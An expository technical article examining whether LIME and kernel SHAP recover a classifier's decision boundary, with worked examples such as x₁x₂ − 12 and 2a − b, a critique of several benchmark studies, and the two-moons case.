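# How well LIME and kernel SHAP recover a classifier's decision boundary

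## How LIME and kernel SHAP explain one prediction, and what counts as recovering the boundary

LIME and kernel SHAP explain a single prediction of a classifier, a program trained to sort inputs into classes. LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, and SHAP for SHapley Additive exPlanations. Both treat the classifier as a black box: they send it inputs and record its outputs, without using its code or parameters. Each method makes many altered copies of the input being explained, runs the classifier on them, and fits a weighted linear model, called the surrogate, to the outputs. The surrogate's coefficients, one per feature, form the attribution, which users usually see as a bar chart of the features that pushed the prediction up or down.

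*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced kernel SHAP, which keeps LIME's regression but changes the weights.

Someone who reads an attribution typically wants to know which features would change the classifier's decision near the input, and how strongly. This is hard to check on a real model because nobody has the right answer to compare with. It can be checked when the classifier is a function simple enough to write down, but even then "right" can be defined in several ways, and LIME and kernel SHAP were designed around different definitions.

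### The score, the boundary and its normal

If a classifier has two features, x₁ and x₂, each possible input is a point on a plane with those features as axes. The classifier computes a score at each point and predicts the positive class wherever the score reaches a threshold. The decision boundary is the line where the regions for the two predicted classes meet.

A classifier with the score f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ − 12, where both features are positive, predicts the positive class when f is zero or more. Its decision boundary is a curve through the points (2, 6), (3, 4), (4, 3) and (6, 2). The boundary normal at each point is perpendicular to the curve and points in the direction in which the score rises fastest. The gradient of the score (the list of its slopes, one per feature) gives this direction, and here it is (x₂, x₁). At (3, 4) the gradient is (4, 3), so a small step in x₁ raises the score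 by a third more than an equally small step in x₂. At (2, 6) it is (6, 2), so x₁ matters three times as much as x₂. On a curved boundary, which feature matters more, and by how much, therefore depends on the point.

Rescaling the score f does not move the decision boundary if the threshold is adjusted to match. For example, if the logistic function converts f into a probability between 0 and 1 and the threshold moves from 0 to 0.5, the boundary stays where it was and every normal keeps its direction. But LIME and kernel SHAP fit their surrogates to the score itself, so such a rescaling can change their output.

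### Tabular LIME, step by step

Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the idea behind LIME with a toy drawing. A winding boundary separates a blue region from a pink one, a bold cross marks the input, and a dashed straight line runs past the cross, following the nearby stretch of boundary and ignoring the rest. Formally, LIME picks the surrogate g from a family of simple models so as to minimise

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))².

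The sum runs over the altered inputs z. Each z has a binary code z′ that marks which words of a document or patches of an image remain, and the surrogate takes only this code as input. The weight π(z) falls with the distance D between z and the explained input, as exp(−D²/σ²). Ω(g) penalises complexity, for instance by capping the number of non-zero coefficients.

Tables of numbers have no words to delete, so the public LIME library handles them differently from text. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyzes the default implementation in detail, and the library's documentation lists the settings. With those defaults and only numerical features, the procedure runs as follows.

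1. The library cuts each feature at its quartiles in a training set, so that four bins hold about a quarter of the data each. It also notes the mean and spread of the data inside every bin.
2. It generates 5,000 samples. For each sample and each feature it picks one of the four bins with equal chance, then draws a value inside that bin from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges.
3. It codes each sample: a feature gets a 1 if its value fell into the same bin as the explained input, and a 0 if it fell into any other.
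4. It sends the sampled values (the values, not the codes) to the black-box model and records the predicted probability of the class in question.
5. It weights each sample by exp(−k / 2ν²), where k is the number of features that landed in a different bin and ν is the kernel width, set to 0.75 times the square root of the number of features.
6. It fits the recorded probabilities to the codes by ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty on large coefficients.
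7. It reports at most ten features, each with its coefficient and the range of its bin, in the style of "feature 3 between 1.5 and 7.8".

The penalty in step 6 has little effect on the fit. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that its constant is 1 while the squared error is summed over thousands of samples, so for reasonable kernel widths the fit is indistinguishable from ordinary least squares.

The weights in step 5 deserve more attention, because they carry the word "local" in LIME's name. With d features, the default width makes the weight of a sample exp(−k / 1.125d). A sample that shares no bin at all with the input has k = d, and its weight is exp(−0.89), or about 0.41, whatever the number of features. So the most remote sample the procedure can produce still counts two-fifths as much as the input itself. There are also a great many remote samples. With ten features, the chance that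 a random sample lands in the input's own bin on all ten is one in 4¹⁰, roughly one in a million, and the library draws 5,000. The default surrogate for a ten-feature model therefore rests almost entirely on points outside the box that contains the input. (Garreau and von Luxburg write the default width as √(0.75d), which is about 15 per cent wider than the documented 0.75√d and would make the weights flatter still.)

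Garreau and von Luxburg derive an explicit formula for the values that the coefficients approach under this scheme as the number of samples grows. For a very wide kernel, the formula reduces to the model's mean output over samples where the feature lies in the input's own bin, minus its mean output over samples where it lies elsewhere. This difference is a sensible quantity but not a slope, and they had already noted in their first analysis, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), that binning loses the obvious link with the gradient. The samples depend on the input only through its bins, so two inputs that share every bin get the same explanation up to random noise, even if the boundary runs between them.

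With bins there is no dashed line either, because the surrogate is a function of zeros and ones, not of positions on the sheet. A user who wants a line has to switch the binning off. Even then, the library draws its samples from a bell curve centred on the mean of the data, unless the user sets another option to centre them on the explained input. Published descriptions do not always match this. For example, *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, which proposes a set of measures for such explanations under the name LEAF, describes LIME's samples as small perturbations around the input. Before comparing two studies of LIME, it is worth checking which variant each one ran.

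### Kernel SHAP, step by step

Kernel SHAP starts from a problem in cooperative game theory. Several players earn a sum together, and the problem is to divide it fairly, given what each subset of them would have earned. For a classifier, the features are the players and the score is the sum they earn.

To score a subset of features, kernel SHAP has to leave the others out, but most models cannot run on a partial input. It therefore uses a mask, which is a list of zeros and ones (called a coalition in game theory). Features with a 1 keep their value from the explained input, and features with a 0 take a value from the background data, a set of reference inputs that the user supplies. If the background data has several rows, the method averages the model's output over them. The resulting score is v(S), where S is the set of features that the mask keeps. Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as the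 expected score given the kept features, then replaced it with the simpler average by assuming that features are independent, so the choice of replacement values matters when they are not.

In the running example, let the explained input be (3, 4) and let the background be the single point (1, 1). The score x₁x₂ − 12 then gives v = −11 with both features masked, −9 with only x₁ kept, −8 with only x₂ kept, and 0 with both kept. The task is to divide the total rise of 11 between the features. If x₁ is revealed first, it contributes 2 and x₂ then contributes 9. If x₂ is revealed first, it contributes 3 and x₁ then contributes 8. The order matters because the score contains an interaction, a joint effect that is not the sum of separate effects. The Shapley value averages each feature's contribution over the two orders, so x₁ gets (2 + 8)/2 = 5 and x₂ gets (9 + 3)/2 = 6.

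For M features the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [s! (M − s − 1)! / M!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain feature i, and s is the size of S. The fraction is the share of all M! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Lundberg and Lee's case for this formula is that it is the only additive attribution with three properties: the attributions and the baseline add up to the model's output at the input (local accuracy); a feature that is absent from the input gets zero (missingness); and if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before next to every combination of the others, its attribution does not fall (consistency). LIME's own choice of weights, they observe, breaks local accuracy or consistency or both.

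Their second result connects the formula with regression. Fit a linear surrogate to the values v(S) over all masks, without any complexity penalty, and give a mask that keeps s of the M features the weight

k(s) = (M − 1) / (C(M, s) · s · (M − s)),

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of M. The coefficients of the surrogate are then exactly the Shapley values. For M = 4 the weights are 3/(4·1·3) = 0.25 for a mask that keeps one feature, 3/(6·2·2) = 0.125 for two, and again 0.25 for three. For the empty and the full mask the formula divides by zero. The infinite weight forces the surrogate to fit those two masks exactly, which fixes its intercept at v(∅) and makes its coefficients add up to the full difference between the explained prediction and the background.

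Kernel SHAP gives a mask that keeps one feature out of four the same weight as a mask that keeps three, even though the first describes a point that is mostly background. Its weights therefore don't measure closeness to the input, unlike LIME's, which can only fall as more features change.

A short calculation shows why the regression returns Shapley values. Take two features i and j, and move a tiny amount from the coefficient of j to that of i, so that the sum of the coefficients stays put. At the best fit, such a move leaves the weighted squared error unchanged to first order. It alters the surrogate's output only on masks that keep exactly one of the two features, and those masks come in pairs: some set T of the other features together with i, and the same T together with j. Writing out the condition and solving it gives

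φᵢ − φⱼ = the weighted average, over all T, of v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}),

with weight k(t + 1) on a set T of size t. Now count. With M = 4 there is one possible T of size 0, there are two of size 1, and there is one of size 2. Multiplied by their weights these come to 1 × 0.25, 2 × 0.125 and 1 × 0.25, all equal. The same happens for every M: each size of T receives a total weight of 1/M, so the average treats all sizes alike. If one instead subtracts the Shapley formula for j from the one for i and collects terms, the result is again an average of v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) in which all sizes count alike. So the regression coefficients and the Shapley values have the same pairwise differences and the same sum, and two lists of numbers with that in common are identical.

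In the two-feature example, the only T is the empty set. The difference φ₁ − φ₂ is −9 − (−8) = −1 and the sum φ₁ + φ₂ is 11, so φ₁ = 5 and φ₂ = 6, as before.

The surrogate fits the model poorly here. With only x₁ kept, it predicts −11 + 5 = −6, but the model returns −9. With only x₂ kept, it predicts −11 + 6 = −5, but the model returns −8. Because x₁ and x₂ interact, an additive surrogate can't remove both errors if it must also match the model with both features kept and with neither kept. The attributions are still exactly the Shapley values, so kernel SHAP can give correct attributions even when its surrogate fits poorly.

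The exact result needs all 2^M masks for M features. By default, the SHAP library evaluates up to 2M + 2,048 masks, which covers all of them for up to 11 features. With more features, it uses a sample, so the attributions have sampling error. Since version 0.47.0, the library also selects ten features by default and drops the rest, so an eleven-feature model should have one feature with an attribution of zero even though every mask is evaluated. Testing the theorem itself requires turning this selection off.

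Finally, the attributions depend on the scale of the score. Applying the same exact computation to the logistic probability instead of x₁x₂ − 12 changes the attributions from 5 and 6 to 0.25 and 0.25 (to two decimals), even though the boundary and its normal stay the same. The probability is practically zero at three of the four masks, so almost the whole rise comes from having both features at once, and the formula divides it equally between them. The library has a setting that converts probabilities to log-odds before fitting, which undoes the logistic function and restores 5 and 6.

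### Four standards of success

At the point (3, 4), the boundary normal gives x₁ more weight than x₂, by 4 to 3. Kernel SHAP, computed exactly, gives x₂ more weight than x₁, by 6 to 5. They differ because the normal describes small steps away from the input, while the Shapley values describe the whole change from the background point (1, 1), over which x₂ increases by 3 and x₁ by only 2. Dividing each Shapley value by the increase in its feature gives average slopes of 2.5 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, which puts x₁ ahead again, but by 5 to 4 rather than 4 to 3. (The LEAF paper uses this division to turn SHAP output into a linear model.) Both attributions are correct under their own definitions, so anyone claiming that an explainer "recovers the boundary" has to specify which of the four definitions in use they mean.

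The most literal standard is agreement on labels, measured by how often the surrogate and the black-box model assign the same class to points in a ball around the input. This is a form of local fidelity, the closeness of the surrogate's outputs to the model's within a stated neighbourhood. It is the nearest to what Ribeiro and colleagues wanted, which was that an explanation must correspond to how the model behaves in the vicinity of the instance. Any claim of agreement has to state the radius, because in a ball that misses the boundary all points have the same label, and a surrogate that always returns that label scores 100 per cent while containing no information about any feature. In a very large ball, a straight line may be unable to follow the boundary. LIME minimises squared error on probabilities rather than disagreement on labels, so a surrogate with small errors on average can still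 put its 0.5 line in the wrong place. The choice of test points matters too. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* measures fidelity on points drawn by LIME's own scheme and concedes that this could favour LIME, whose surrogate minimises error on such points.

One can instead treat the coefficients as a vector and measure its angle to the boundary normal. Only direction matters, so an attribution of (8, 6) is as good as (4, 3). This measure suits someone who wants to know the smallest change to the input that would flip the decision. It requires a surrogate whose coefficients are slopes and, when the input is not on the boundary, a choice of boundary point. Default LIME's coefficients are not slopes because it bins the features. Kernel SHAP returns contributions, which become slopes only after a division like the one above.

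Lundberg and Lee built kernel SHAP to meet the standard of matching additive contributions. The ground truth for this standard is the Shapley value for a stated background, which the method recovers exactly if it evaluates every mask. A test against this standard checks whether the software is correct and the number of samples is sufficient, but it cannot show that the contributions are what a user needed.

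The weakest standard for recovering the boundary requires only that the explanation name the relevant features, whatever their order, sign or size. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME this way on reviews of books and DVDs. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any one review, so they knew which words each model used, and asked LIME for ten words per review. LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of the used words for both kinds of model on both datasets. This is good evidence that LIME finds the features a model uses, but it is no evidence about boundaries, because a word counts as found whatever coefficient LIME gives it. The experiment also used the presence and absence of words as features, so it did not test the quartile bins that users of the tabular version get.

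*To trust or not to trust an explanation* distinguishes the methods by what makes a feature important. A feature is important in LIME if varying it around the input changes the output a lot, and in SHAP if moving it from its background value to its actual value does. The paper concludes that the two kinds of explanation are "not directly comparable". Sarpong and Commey (2026) go further in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind such methods. They write that when two methods disagree, the question of which is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which assumptions one prefers. Disagreement is also common. In a comparison of six attribution methods that they cite, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

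That conclusion holds only while the standard is unspecified. Once someone specifies it, an explanation can be right or wrong, and we can look for the cause of a low score. If more samples remove the error, the cause was sampling. If the error remains with any number of samples but shrinks with the neighbourhood, the linear surrogate could not fit the function over the whole region. If an exact computation still scores badly, as the 5 and 6 do against a normal of (4, 3), the method was designed to compute something else, and no accuracy setting will help.

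### The model and the function behind the data

Tests with known answers often use synthetic data. A researcher writes a rule, generates labelled examples from it, trains a classifier on the examples, and compares an explanation of the classifier with the rule. The rule and the trained classifier are separate functions, and the explainer has access only to the classifier.

Suppose the rule is the one above, positive where x₁x₂ is at least 12, and the trained model is cruder, predicting positive where x₁ + x₂ is at least 7. Both boundaries pass through (3, 4), where the rule's normal is (4, 3) and the model's is (1, 1). If explanations are scored against the rule, an explainer that returns equal coefficients loses marks even though it describes the model perfectly, while one that returns (4, 3) gets full marks for a false description of the model. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations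 and How to Tackle It* (Rahnama, 2023) named this confusion the blame problem, which arises when one cannot tell whether a poor result is the fault of the explanation or of the black-box model.

Rahnama sorts the ways of evaluating explanations into five groups and finds the blame problem in four of them: tests that delete or perturb features, comparison with the rule behind synthetic data, tests that randomise the model's parameters, and judgements by human subjects. Rahnama illustrates the first group with a photograph of a bird. LIME marks the bird's body as important, but the network still predicts a bird after the tester blanks out the body. This is usually taken to mean that LIME was wrong, but Rahnama argues that the network may be at fault, because it gives confident wrong answers on mutilated pictures.

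This example is less clear-cut than the synthetic one. LIME is meant to describe what the network does, whether or not that is sensible, and a network that still returns "bird" without the body may not depend on the body. A better objection is that a blanked-out picture is an odd input, and the network's behaviour on it may have little to do with how it treats real photographs. There is no such doubt with the synthetic data, because the rule and the model are two different functions.

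The fifth group avoids this problem by using a black-box model that is itself readable, such as a sparse logistic regression. The ground truth then comes from the model that the explainer queried, so a bad score cannot be due to the model. Ribeiro and colleagues' test with the book and DVD reviews is of this kind. One can also skip training and give the explainer a written-down function as its black box. Rahnama warns that evaluation with readable models has its own limits, and the running example shows one. The function x₁x₂ − 12 is easy to read, but it still has two different ground truths at (3, 4): 4 to 3 for small steps, and 5 to 6 for contributions measured from (1, 1).

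## Linear and additive models, where the right answer can be read from the formula

Suppose a classifier has the score 2a − b and predicts the positive class when the score is zero or more. At the input (a, b) = (0.1, 1), the score is −0.8, so the prediction is negative. The decision boundary is the line b = 2a, and its normal is (2, −1). With (0, 0) as the background, revealing a adds 0.2 to the score and revealing b subtracts 1, in either order, so the Shapley values are (0.2, −1).

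Both lists are correct, but they differ considerably. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at a right angle, is (2 × 0.2 + 1 × 1) / (√5 × √1.04), or about 0.61. They also rank the features in opposite order. The normal ranks a first because a has a larger effect per unit change. Raising a by 0.4 flips the prediction, while b would have to fall by 0.8. The Shapley values rank b first because b accounts for nearly all of the difference between this input and the background.

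If a linear score is w₀ + Σ wⱼxⱼ and mⱼ is the average of feature j in the background data, the Shapley value of feature j is wⱼ(xⱼ − mⱼ). Dividing the Shapley value by xⱼ − mⱼ therefore gives the exact weight, here 0.2/0.1 = 2 and −1/1 = −1, whereas the same division gave only average slopes for x₁x₂ − 12. It fails only when a feature equals its background average, because the divisor is then zero.

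Linear scores also remove two of the three sources of error. A linear surrogate can fit a linear function perfectly over any neighbourhood, so there is no misfit. Kernel SHAP has no sampling error either, because the score of a mask is the background score plus the contributions of the kept features, which is a linear function of the mask's zeros and ones. Least squares finds the right coefficients from any set of masks varied enough to separate the features' effects. LIME with its bins switched off also returns the weights, apart from a rescaling of the features and the tiny effect of the ridge penalty. So if either method does badly on a linear score, the cause should be the definition of "correct" or a setting in the software.

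### Twenty datasets, then forty

Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021) built a test from such formulas in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*. For logistic regression, they took each term wⱼxⱼ of the linear score as the true importance of feature j. That score is the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability. They did the same for Gaussian naive Bayes, which describes each feature by one bell curve per class. Its log-odds are also a sum with one term per feature, the log of the ratio between the heights of the two curves at the feature's value. Because the terms come from the trained model itself, the blame problem does not arise.

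They trained logistic regression and naive Bayes models on 20 public tabular datasets and gave LIME and kernel SHAP the log-odds to explain, with 5,000 samples each. They then ranked the attributions and the true terms by absolute value and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. LIME averaged 0.497 and SHAP 0.396 for logistic regression, and 0.552 and 0.401 for naive Bayes. Results varied widely between datasets. LIME scored 0.81 and SHAP 0.898 for logistic regression on a dataset of banknote measurements, but LIME scored 0.048 on Donors and SHAP −0.301 on Insurance.

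In a later round, the group expanded the test to 40 datasets and added linear regression. It aimed for average correlations above 0.7 and considered any below 0.5 unacceptable. LIME and SHAP passed for every regression dataset but failed for many classification datasets. For logistic regression on the Audit dataset, no explainer averaged more than 0.075, although LIME had scored 0.515 on the same dataset in the first round.

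The difference between the results for linear and logistic regression is strange, because the output of a linear regression and the log-odds of a logistic regression are both linear functions of the features. An explainer that can only query the models cannot treat them differently. The group suggested that LIME and SHAP perform worse on classifiers because they explain probabilities, but in this test they explained log-odds. It also suggested that the classifiers have more complex boundaries, which may be true of naive Bayes but not of logistic regression, whose boundary is flat.

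Local permutation importance (LPI), the third explainer in the test, replaces one feature's value with the values from other rows of the data and averages the change in the output. On any additive function, this average is the exact Shapley value with its sign reversed, provided that kernel SHAP uses the same rows as its background. Since the test ignores signs, LPI and kernel SHAP should have scored the same. But LPI averaged 0.55 for logistic regression and 0.629 for naive Bayes, well ahead of SHAP, and Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues write that they have no good explanation for its lead. The gap must therefore come from kernel SHAP's settings, such as a different background or the library's automatic selection of features. They report the number of samples but neither of these settings.

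LPI's own shortfall has a different cause, at least in part. The product wⱼxⱼ depends on where zero falls on feature j's scale. In their small worked example, a logistic regression gives a weight of 0.422 to each of two yes-or-no inputs, coded 1 and 0. For the input (1, 0), the true importances are 0.422 and 0. If each feature is 1 half the time in the background data, however, the Shapley values are 0.211 and −0.211, because a "no" lowers the log-odds as much as a "yes" raises them. Coding "no" as −1 would change the products without changing the model's predictions. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues defend the products as the only decomposition that the model uses. That is true of the formula as written, but moving a constant from a term into the intercept gives the same function with a different decomposition.

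This also helps to explain why preprocessing mattered so much, since rescaling the features moves their zero points and so changes the ground truth. Rescaling every numerical feature to run from 0 to 1, instead of standardising it (subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread), lowered LIME's average for logistic regression from 0.497 to 0.15. Scaling by medians and quartiles raised SHAP's from 0.396 to 0.618. The models' predictive accuracy hardly changed.

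But the choice of zero cannot fully explain the low scores. On a dataset with only standardised numerical features, all the averages mⱼ are zero, so wⱼxⱼ equals wⱼ(xⱼ − mⱼ), and LPI and kernel SHAP should both score 1 for logistic regression. On the banknote data, which have no categorical features, they scored 0.778 and 0.898. Something else in the experiment must have lowered these scores, and until it is found, the average scores are weak evidence that either method fails on linear models.

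### What changes when the explainer sees probabilities

Users often give LIME and SHAP the predicted probability rather than the log-odds. As with x₁x₂ − 12, this changes the Shapley values, and it can reorder them even when the log-odds are linear. Suppose a logistic regression has log-odds of −2 at the background, and three features contribute 4, 1.5 and −2 at the input. The log-odds there are 1.5, a probability of 0.82. The third feature outweighs the second on the log-odds scale, but the exact Shapley values for the probability are 0.68, 0.22 and −0.20, so the second outweighs the third on the probability scale.

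The order changes because the logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, so a feature's effect on the probability depends on the score before it is added. The second feature has the most effect when it is added first, raising the probability from 0.12 to 0.38, or last, raising it from 0.50 to 0.82. The features therefore interact in their effect on the probability, even though the model is additive in the score. Because the output is no longer linear in the mask, kernel SHAP is also no longer guaranteed to give the exact answer from a sample of masks.

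The gradient of the probability is p(1 − p) times the model's weight vector, so it still points along the boundary normal. LIME without bins draws its samples from a Gaussian and weights them with a Gaussian kernel, so the weighted samples are also Gaussian. For such samples, the slope of the best linear fit equals the function's average gradient, which here is a multiple of the model's weight vector. With enough samples, LIME without bins therefore finds the right direction even from probabilities. Where p is close to 0 or 1, the coefficients are very small and sampling noise can exceed them.

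### Two thousand random formulas

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, used 2,000 randomly generated formulas instead of trained models for the main part of their study. Each formula had 2 to 1,024 features and was a sum of terms built from operations such as products, squares, logarithms and sines. A term could involve up to three features, and up to 95 per cent of the features could be irrelevant. They sampled each feature independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. The ground truth was the value of each term at the input.

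LIME and SHAP return one number per feature, so a term such as log(x₁x₄) has no counterpart in their output. Carmichael and Scheirer's algorithm solves this by grouping terms and attributions that share features, then comparing the sums within each group. This makes the test lenient when many terms share features. Their example, x₁ + exp(x₄) + log(x₁x₄) + x₄/x₁, falls into a single group, so the comparison only checks whether the attributions add up to the output. They therefore also report how closely the groups match individual terms, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

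They also converted the explainers' outputs to a common form before comparing them. For LIME, they switched off the bins, undid the standardisation and multiplied each coefficient by the feature's value. For SHAP, they added the matching term's average over the background back to each contribution. Adding this average removes the zero-point problem, because for an additive formula it turns wⱼ(xⱼ − mⱼ) back into wⱼxⱼ.

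Of the five explainers the researchers tested, SHAP came closest to the truth. All five got worse as the number of features, the number of interactions or the number of features per interaction grew. After discarding 16 formulas that gave invalid numbers, the researchers got explanations from SHAP for 91 per cent of the rest and from LIME for 39 per cent. They attribute LIME's failures mostly to formulas that are valid only over a narrow range. When LIME samples from a bell curve with the same spread as the data, about one value in twelve falls outside the interval from −1 to 1, and a single invalid result, such as the logarithm of a negative number, can ruin the regression. Kernel SHAP's replacement values never leave the range of the background data.

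LIME's average error covers only the formulas it could explain. In Carmichael and Scheirer's plots, LIME seems to improve as the number of features grows, which they explain by noting that it could explain only the simpler formulas among the large ones. A comparison of LIME and SHAP would have to be limited to the formulas both could process, so it would still leave out those on which LIME failed.

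They blame the explainers' errors on assumptions such as independent features and local linearity. This can't be the whole explanation for SHAP on the random formulas, because the features were independent by design. Shapley values also always add up to the full difference from the background, and in an additive formula this holds within each group of terms that shares no features with the rest. Exact Shapley values would therefore have passed this test perfectly, however complicated the interactions. The remaining possible causes are too few masks (the library's default is about 4,100 for 1,024 features) and the background, which they condensed to 100 representative points. If the averages they added back came from the full data instead, that would create another error.

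Multiplying LIME's coefficient by the feature's value can misstate the contribution of a curved term, however many samples LIME uses. For example, the term (a − 2)² contributes 1 to the score at a = 1, but its slope there is −2. A surrogate that matches this slope exactly has the coefficient −2, and multiplying by the value of a gives −2, which has the wrong sign and is twice the size. The surrogate puts the missing 3 in its intercept, which the comparison ignores. In an earlier version of the study, *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2021) used the same mismatch between slope and contribution to argue against taking gradients as ground truth. The mismatch is an equally good argument against judging LIME by contributions when the terms are curved.

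They repeated the comparison on trained additive models. Some were generalized additive models (GAMs), which add up smooth curves for single features or small groups of features, and others were neural networks made of separate parts whose outputs add up. The table gives the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) from the truth.

| Dataset | Model | LIME | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
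| Boston (house prices) | GAM | 0.709 | 0.001 |
| Boston (house prices) | Neural network | 0.182 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | GAM | 0.781 | 0.000 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | Neural network | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| FICO (home-equity credit) | GAM | 0.949 | 0.003 |
| FICO (home-equity credit) | Neural network | 0.193 | 0.001 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Neural network | 0.253 | 0.049 |

For scale, the two correct answers for 2a − b are 0.39 apart on this measure. The algebra predicts SHAP's near-zero errors for additive models once the averages are restored. These errors make it seem even more likely that the low correlations in the test by Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues came from its settings. The match between groups and terms was good for Boston and COMPAS, at about 0.97, but only 0.66 for FICO and 0.5 for the digits, so the last three rows are weaker evidence about individual features.

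Carmichael and Scheirer also checked whether explainers whose attributions sum more closely to the prediction give more faithful attributions. Across the explainers, the rank correlation between closeness and faithfulness was 1 for the neural network on COMPAS and 0.2 for the GAM on FICO, so a surrogate can approximate the prediction well and still attribute it to the wrong features.

### Whether the choice of ground truth decides the winner

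The OpenXAI benchmark, which Agarwal and colleagues released in 2022, uses the weights of a logistic regression as the ground truth for every input. Methods that use the model's gradients, such as SmoothGrad, matched these weights more closely than LIME and SHAP did. This was almost inevitable, because SmoothGrad averages gradients at slightly altered copies of the input, and every gradient of a logistic regression is a multiple of the weights. Kernel SHAP scores lower even when its Shapley values are exact, as when it returns (0.2, −1) for a model with weights (2, −1).

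OpenXAI also reports prediction gaps, which need no ground truth. They measure how much the prediction changes when the tester alters the features that an explanation rates as important, or those it rates as unimportant. An explanation can do well on this measure and still disagree with the model's weights. For the model 2a − b at a = 0.1 and b = 1, resetting b to 0 changes the score by 1, while resetting a changes it by only 0.2. An explanation that ranks b first therefore does better on a prediction gap measured this way, even though a has the larger weight.

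For exact versions of the methods, the choice of ground truth determines which one scores better. Using the weights favours LIME, and using weight times value favours SHAP. On 2a − b with features of equal spread, for example, LIME without bins has a cosine similarity of 1 with the weights and 0.61 with the contributions measured from (0, 0). Kernel SHAP has a similarity of 0.61 with the weights and 1 with the contributions.

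The experiments only partly support this objection. It fits SHAP's large lead in the study by Carmichael and Scheirer, which used contributions as the ground truth. But Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues also used weight times value as a ground truth, and LIME beat SHAP on average for both kinds of model. Apart from the doubtful SHAP settings, the likely reason is that LIME bins features by default. For a linear score, its coefficient is then the weight times the difference between the feature's average in the input's bin and its average outside that bin, which is closer to a contribution than to a slope. The objection therefore holds for LIME without bins, but default LIME can lose under either ground truth.

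Converting the outputs first, as Carmichael and Scheirer did, is a fair remedy when the score is linear, because slopes and contributions then contain the same information. When a term is curved, a single slope is not enough to recover the contribution, so a benchmark has to choose which of the two to test.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has added datasets and measures but has not settled these points. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, ran LIME, kernel SHAP and feature ablation on 32 classification datasets, with logistic regression among the models. They found that explanation quality did not always follow the model's predictive performance and seemed to depend more on the dataset's complexity and feature distribution. To measure faithfulness, they changed or replaced features and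 observed how the prediction changed, without using the additive terms that logistic regression provides. On a linear score, replacing one feature with its baseline changes the output by exactly that feature's Shapley value for that baseline, so such measures are inherently biased toward contributions over slopes.

In 2025, Islam, Weber and colleagues built an additive baseline for models that predict flight take-off delays (*Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models*). The baseline multiplies each feature's value by a weight and scales the products so that they add up to the prediction, so its attributions depend on each feature's arbitrary zero point. They compared it with LIME and with a version of SHAP designed for tree models, so their SHAP results aren't evidence about kernel SHAP's sampling or regression.

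Moustafa's doctoral project, *A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods*, presented in the same year, generates data from twelve kinds of rule with known features, two of them linear, and records which rule produced each label. Moustafa scores an explanation on whether it names the rule's features and, where the rule has coefficients, whether it ranks them correctly. He tests LIME and Anchor, a method that explains predictions by if-then rules, but describes the results only in general terms and leaves SHAP for later. Because the ground truth is the rule and not the trained model, a low score may mean that the model failed to learn the rule, not that the explanation misrepresents the model.

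## The two-moons classifier, where LIME follows the overall boundary and misses the nearby one

When a classifier's score is linear, the boundary normal is the same everywhere, so LIME can sample far from the input and still find the right direction, but this doesn't work when the boundary is curved. The usual test case is two moons (also called half-moons), a synthetic dataset with two features. Each class forms a crescent, and the tip of each crescent sits in the hollow of the other. A boundary that separates them looks like an S lying on its side, so its slope changes considerably along its length.

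### Three inputs, three similar lines

Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, trained a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees, on a two-moons dataset of 1,000 points. They then ran LIME on three points from different parts of the plane. For each point they drew the line along which the surrogate's output equals 0.5, and compared it with the forest's own boundary. (Because they compared it with the forest and not with the rule behind the data, the blame problem does not arise.)

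LIME's three lines had similar slopes, although the nearest parts of the forest's boundary clearly differed from one another and were much steeper than the lines. Near one of the points, the boundary falls from left to right while LIME's line rises. Laugel and colleagues concluded that LIME sometimes approximates the boundary's overall shape instead of the part near the input, so that features that matter everywhere hide those that matter only locally.

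To get such lines, they had to switch off LIME's binning. Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *bLIMEy*, object that this removes one of the ways LIME keeps an explanation local, which makes the comparison with other methods unfair. The objection is fair in that the finding applies only to LIME without bins. But default LIME doesn't necessarily do better, because the bins hide the boundary in a different way.

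### Why the lines come out alike

Laugel and colleagues attribute LIME's failure to find the nearby boundary to how it samples. LIME draws samples from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the whole dataset, wherever the input lies, and only afterwards gives more weight to those near the input.

LIME's weights do little to concentrate the samples near the input. When the features are rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the samples follow a bell curve around 0. The weight exp(−d²/2ν²), where d is the distance to the input x and ν is the kernel width, is a bell curve around x. Their product is a bell curve centred at x/(1 + ν²) with variance ν²/(1 + ν²). With two features, the default width is 0.75√2, so ν² is 1.125. The weighted samples therefore centre on 0.47x, less than halfway from the middle of the data to the input, with a standard deviation of 0.73. For two inputs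 three standard deviations apart, the centres of the weighted samples are only 1.4 apart. The two sets of weighted samples overlap heavily, so the lines fitted to them are similar.

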